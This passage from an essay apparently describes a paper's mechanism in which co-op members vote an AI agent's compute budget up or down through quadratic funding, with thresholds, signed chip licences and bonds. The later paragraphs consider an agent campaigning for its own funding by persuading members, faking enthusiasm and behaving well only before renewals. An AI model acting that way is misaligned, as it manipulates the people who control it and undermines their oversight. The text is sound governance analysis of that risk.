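All these rules assume that agents have earned a vote. If an agent hasn't, people can keep all the votes and use them to control how much it may do. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) work out a mechanism in which people do this by funding or defunding the agent's computing power.

The co-operative could apply it to the repair agent as follows. At the start of each period, every verified member receives credits that have no other use. She can spend them on authorising the agent or on halting it. The agent has no credits and cannot contribute. When the period for contributions ends, the quadratic funding formula adds up each side:

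support = (Σ √*x*ᵢ)²  opposition = (Σ √*z*ⱼ)²

Here, *x*ᵢ is supporter *i*'s contribution and *z*ⱼ is objector *j*'s. In an example from the paper, five supporters give 4 credits each and one objector gives 36. The objector gives more than the supporters combined, but support comes to (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition to 36, so the agent runs.

Support must exceed opposition by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent is at least as high as the margin for letting it continue, so that small changes of opinion don't switch it on and off. Support must also reach a participation floor, whatever the opposition. Suppose the floor is 2,500, the starting margin 1,500 and the continuing margin 1,000, and every participant contributes one credit:

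| Supporters | Objectors | Support | Opposition | Lead | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | The agent stays off, because support is below the floor |
| 60 | 40 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,000 | The agent starts |
| 55 | 45 | 3,025 | 2,025 | 1,000 | A running agent continues, but a new one could not start |
| 54 | 46 | 2,916 | 2,116 | 800 | The agent stops |

The floor prevents 40 enthusiasts from authorising an agent while everyone else isn't paying attention. Chandra and colleagues describe it as a requirement for broad support, but one member who contributed 2,500 credits could meet it alone. The objector in their example could also have stopped the agent by raising his contribution from 36 to just over 100 credits. They concede that the formula only partly corrects for wealth. Equal credit allowances would help, as long as members couldn't trade them. The mechanism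 also depends on every contributor being a distinct human, since quadratic funding rewards false identities.

If the agent gets permission, it receives a computing budget that grows with the lead, up to a safety ceiling that outside experts set and more support can't raise. The chips receive this budget in a signed licence and stop when the budget runs out or the licence expires, so whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority. If the agent doesn't get permission, members get their credits back, with a bonus for those who contributed early. The company deploying the agent also puts up a bond. If reviewers confirm that an authorised agent did harm, the money goes to the objectors it harmed.

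Chandra and colleagues think the mechanism suits agents that serve a definite community, do nothing irreversible and produce results that others can check. They rate agents that manage a city's resources or a DAO's treasury as strong candidates, and agents in a member-owned business as moderate ones. They exclude weapons and personal assistants, which answer to one person. The design offers nothing to an agent with interests of its own, which people could switch off without hearing its case. But the design might discourage copying if an agent and its 900 copies had to share one computing budget.

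Chandra and colleagues leave open the problem that the agent can influence the people who decide its budget. Unlike a bridge or other public project, a capable agent can campaign for its own funding by persuading members, faking popular enthusiasm or behaving especially well before each decision. The repair agent might repaint the common room whenever its licence was due for renewal and neglect the pipes that nobody sees. Members would then give it more computing power, which it could use to influence them further.

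Chandra and colleagues suggest basing compensation on verified results instead of opinion, separating the people who run the agent from those who govern it, and treating a halt as a pause for review. They say these measures limit the problem without solving it. Checking results also depends on trusted reviewers, because hardware can show how much computing an agent used but not whether it did harm. Two chambers have the same weakness, because the 9,000 agents need 501 people to agree with them, and persuading that many may be easier than outvoting them.
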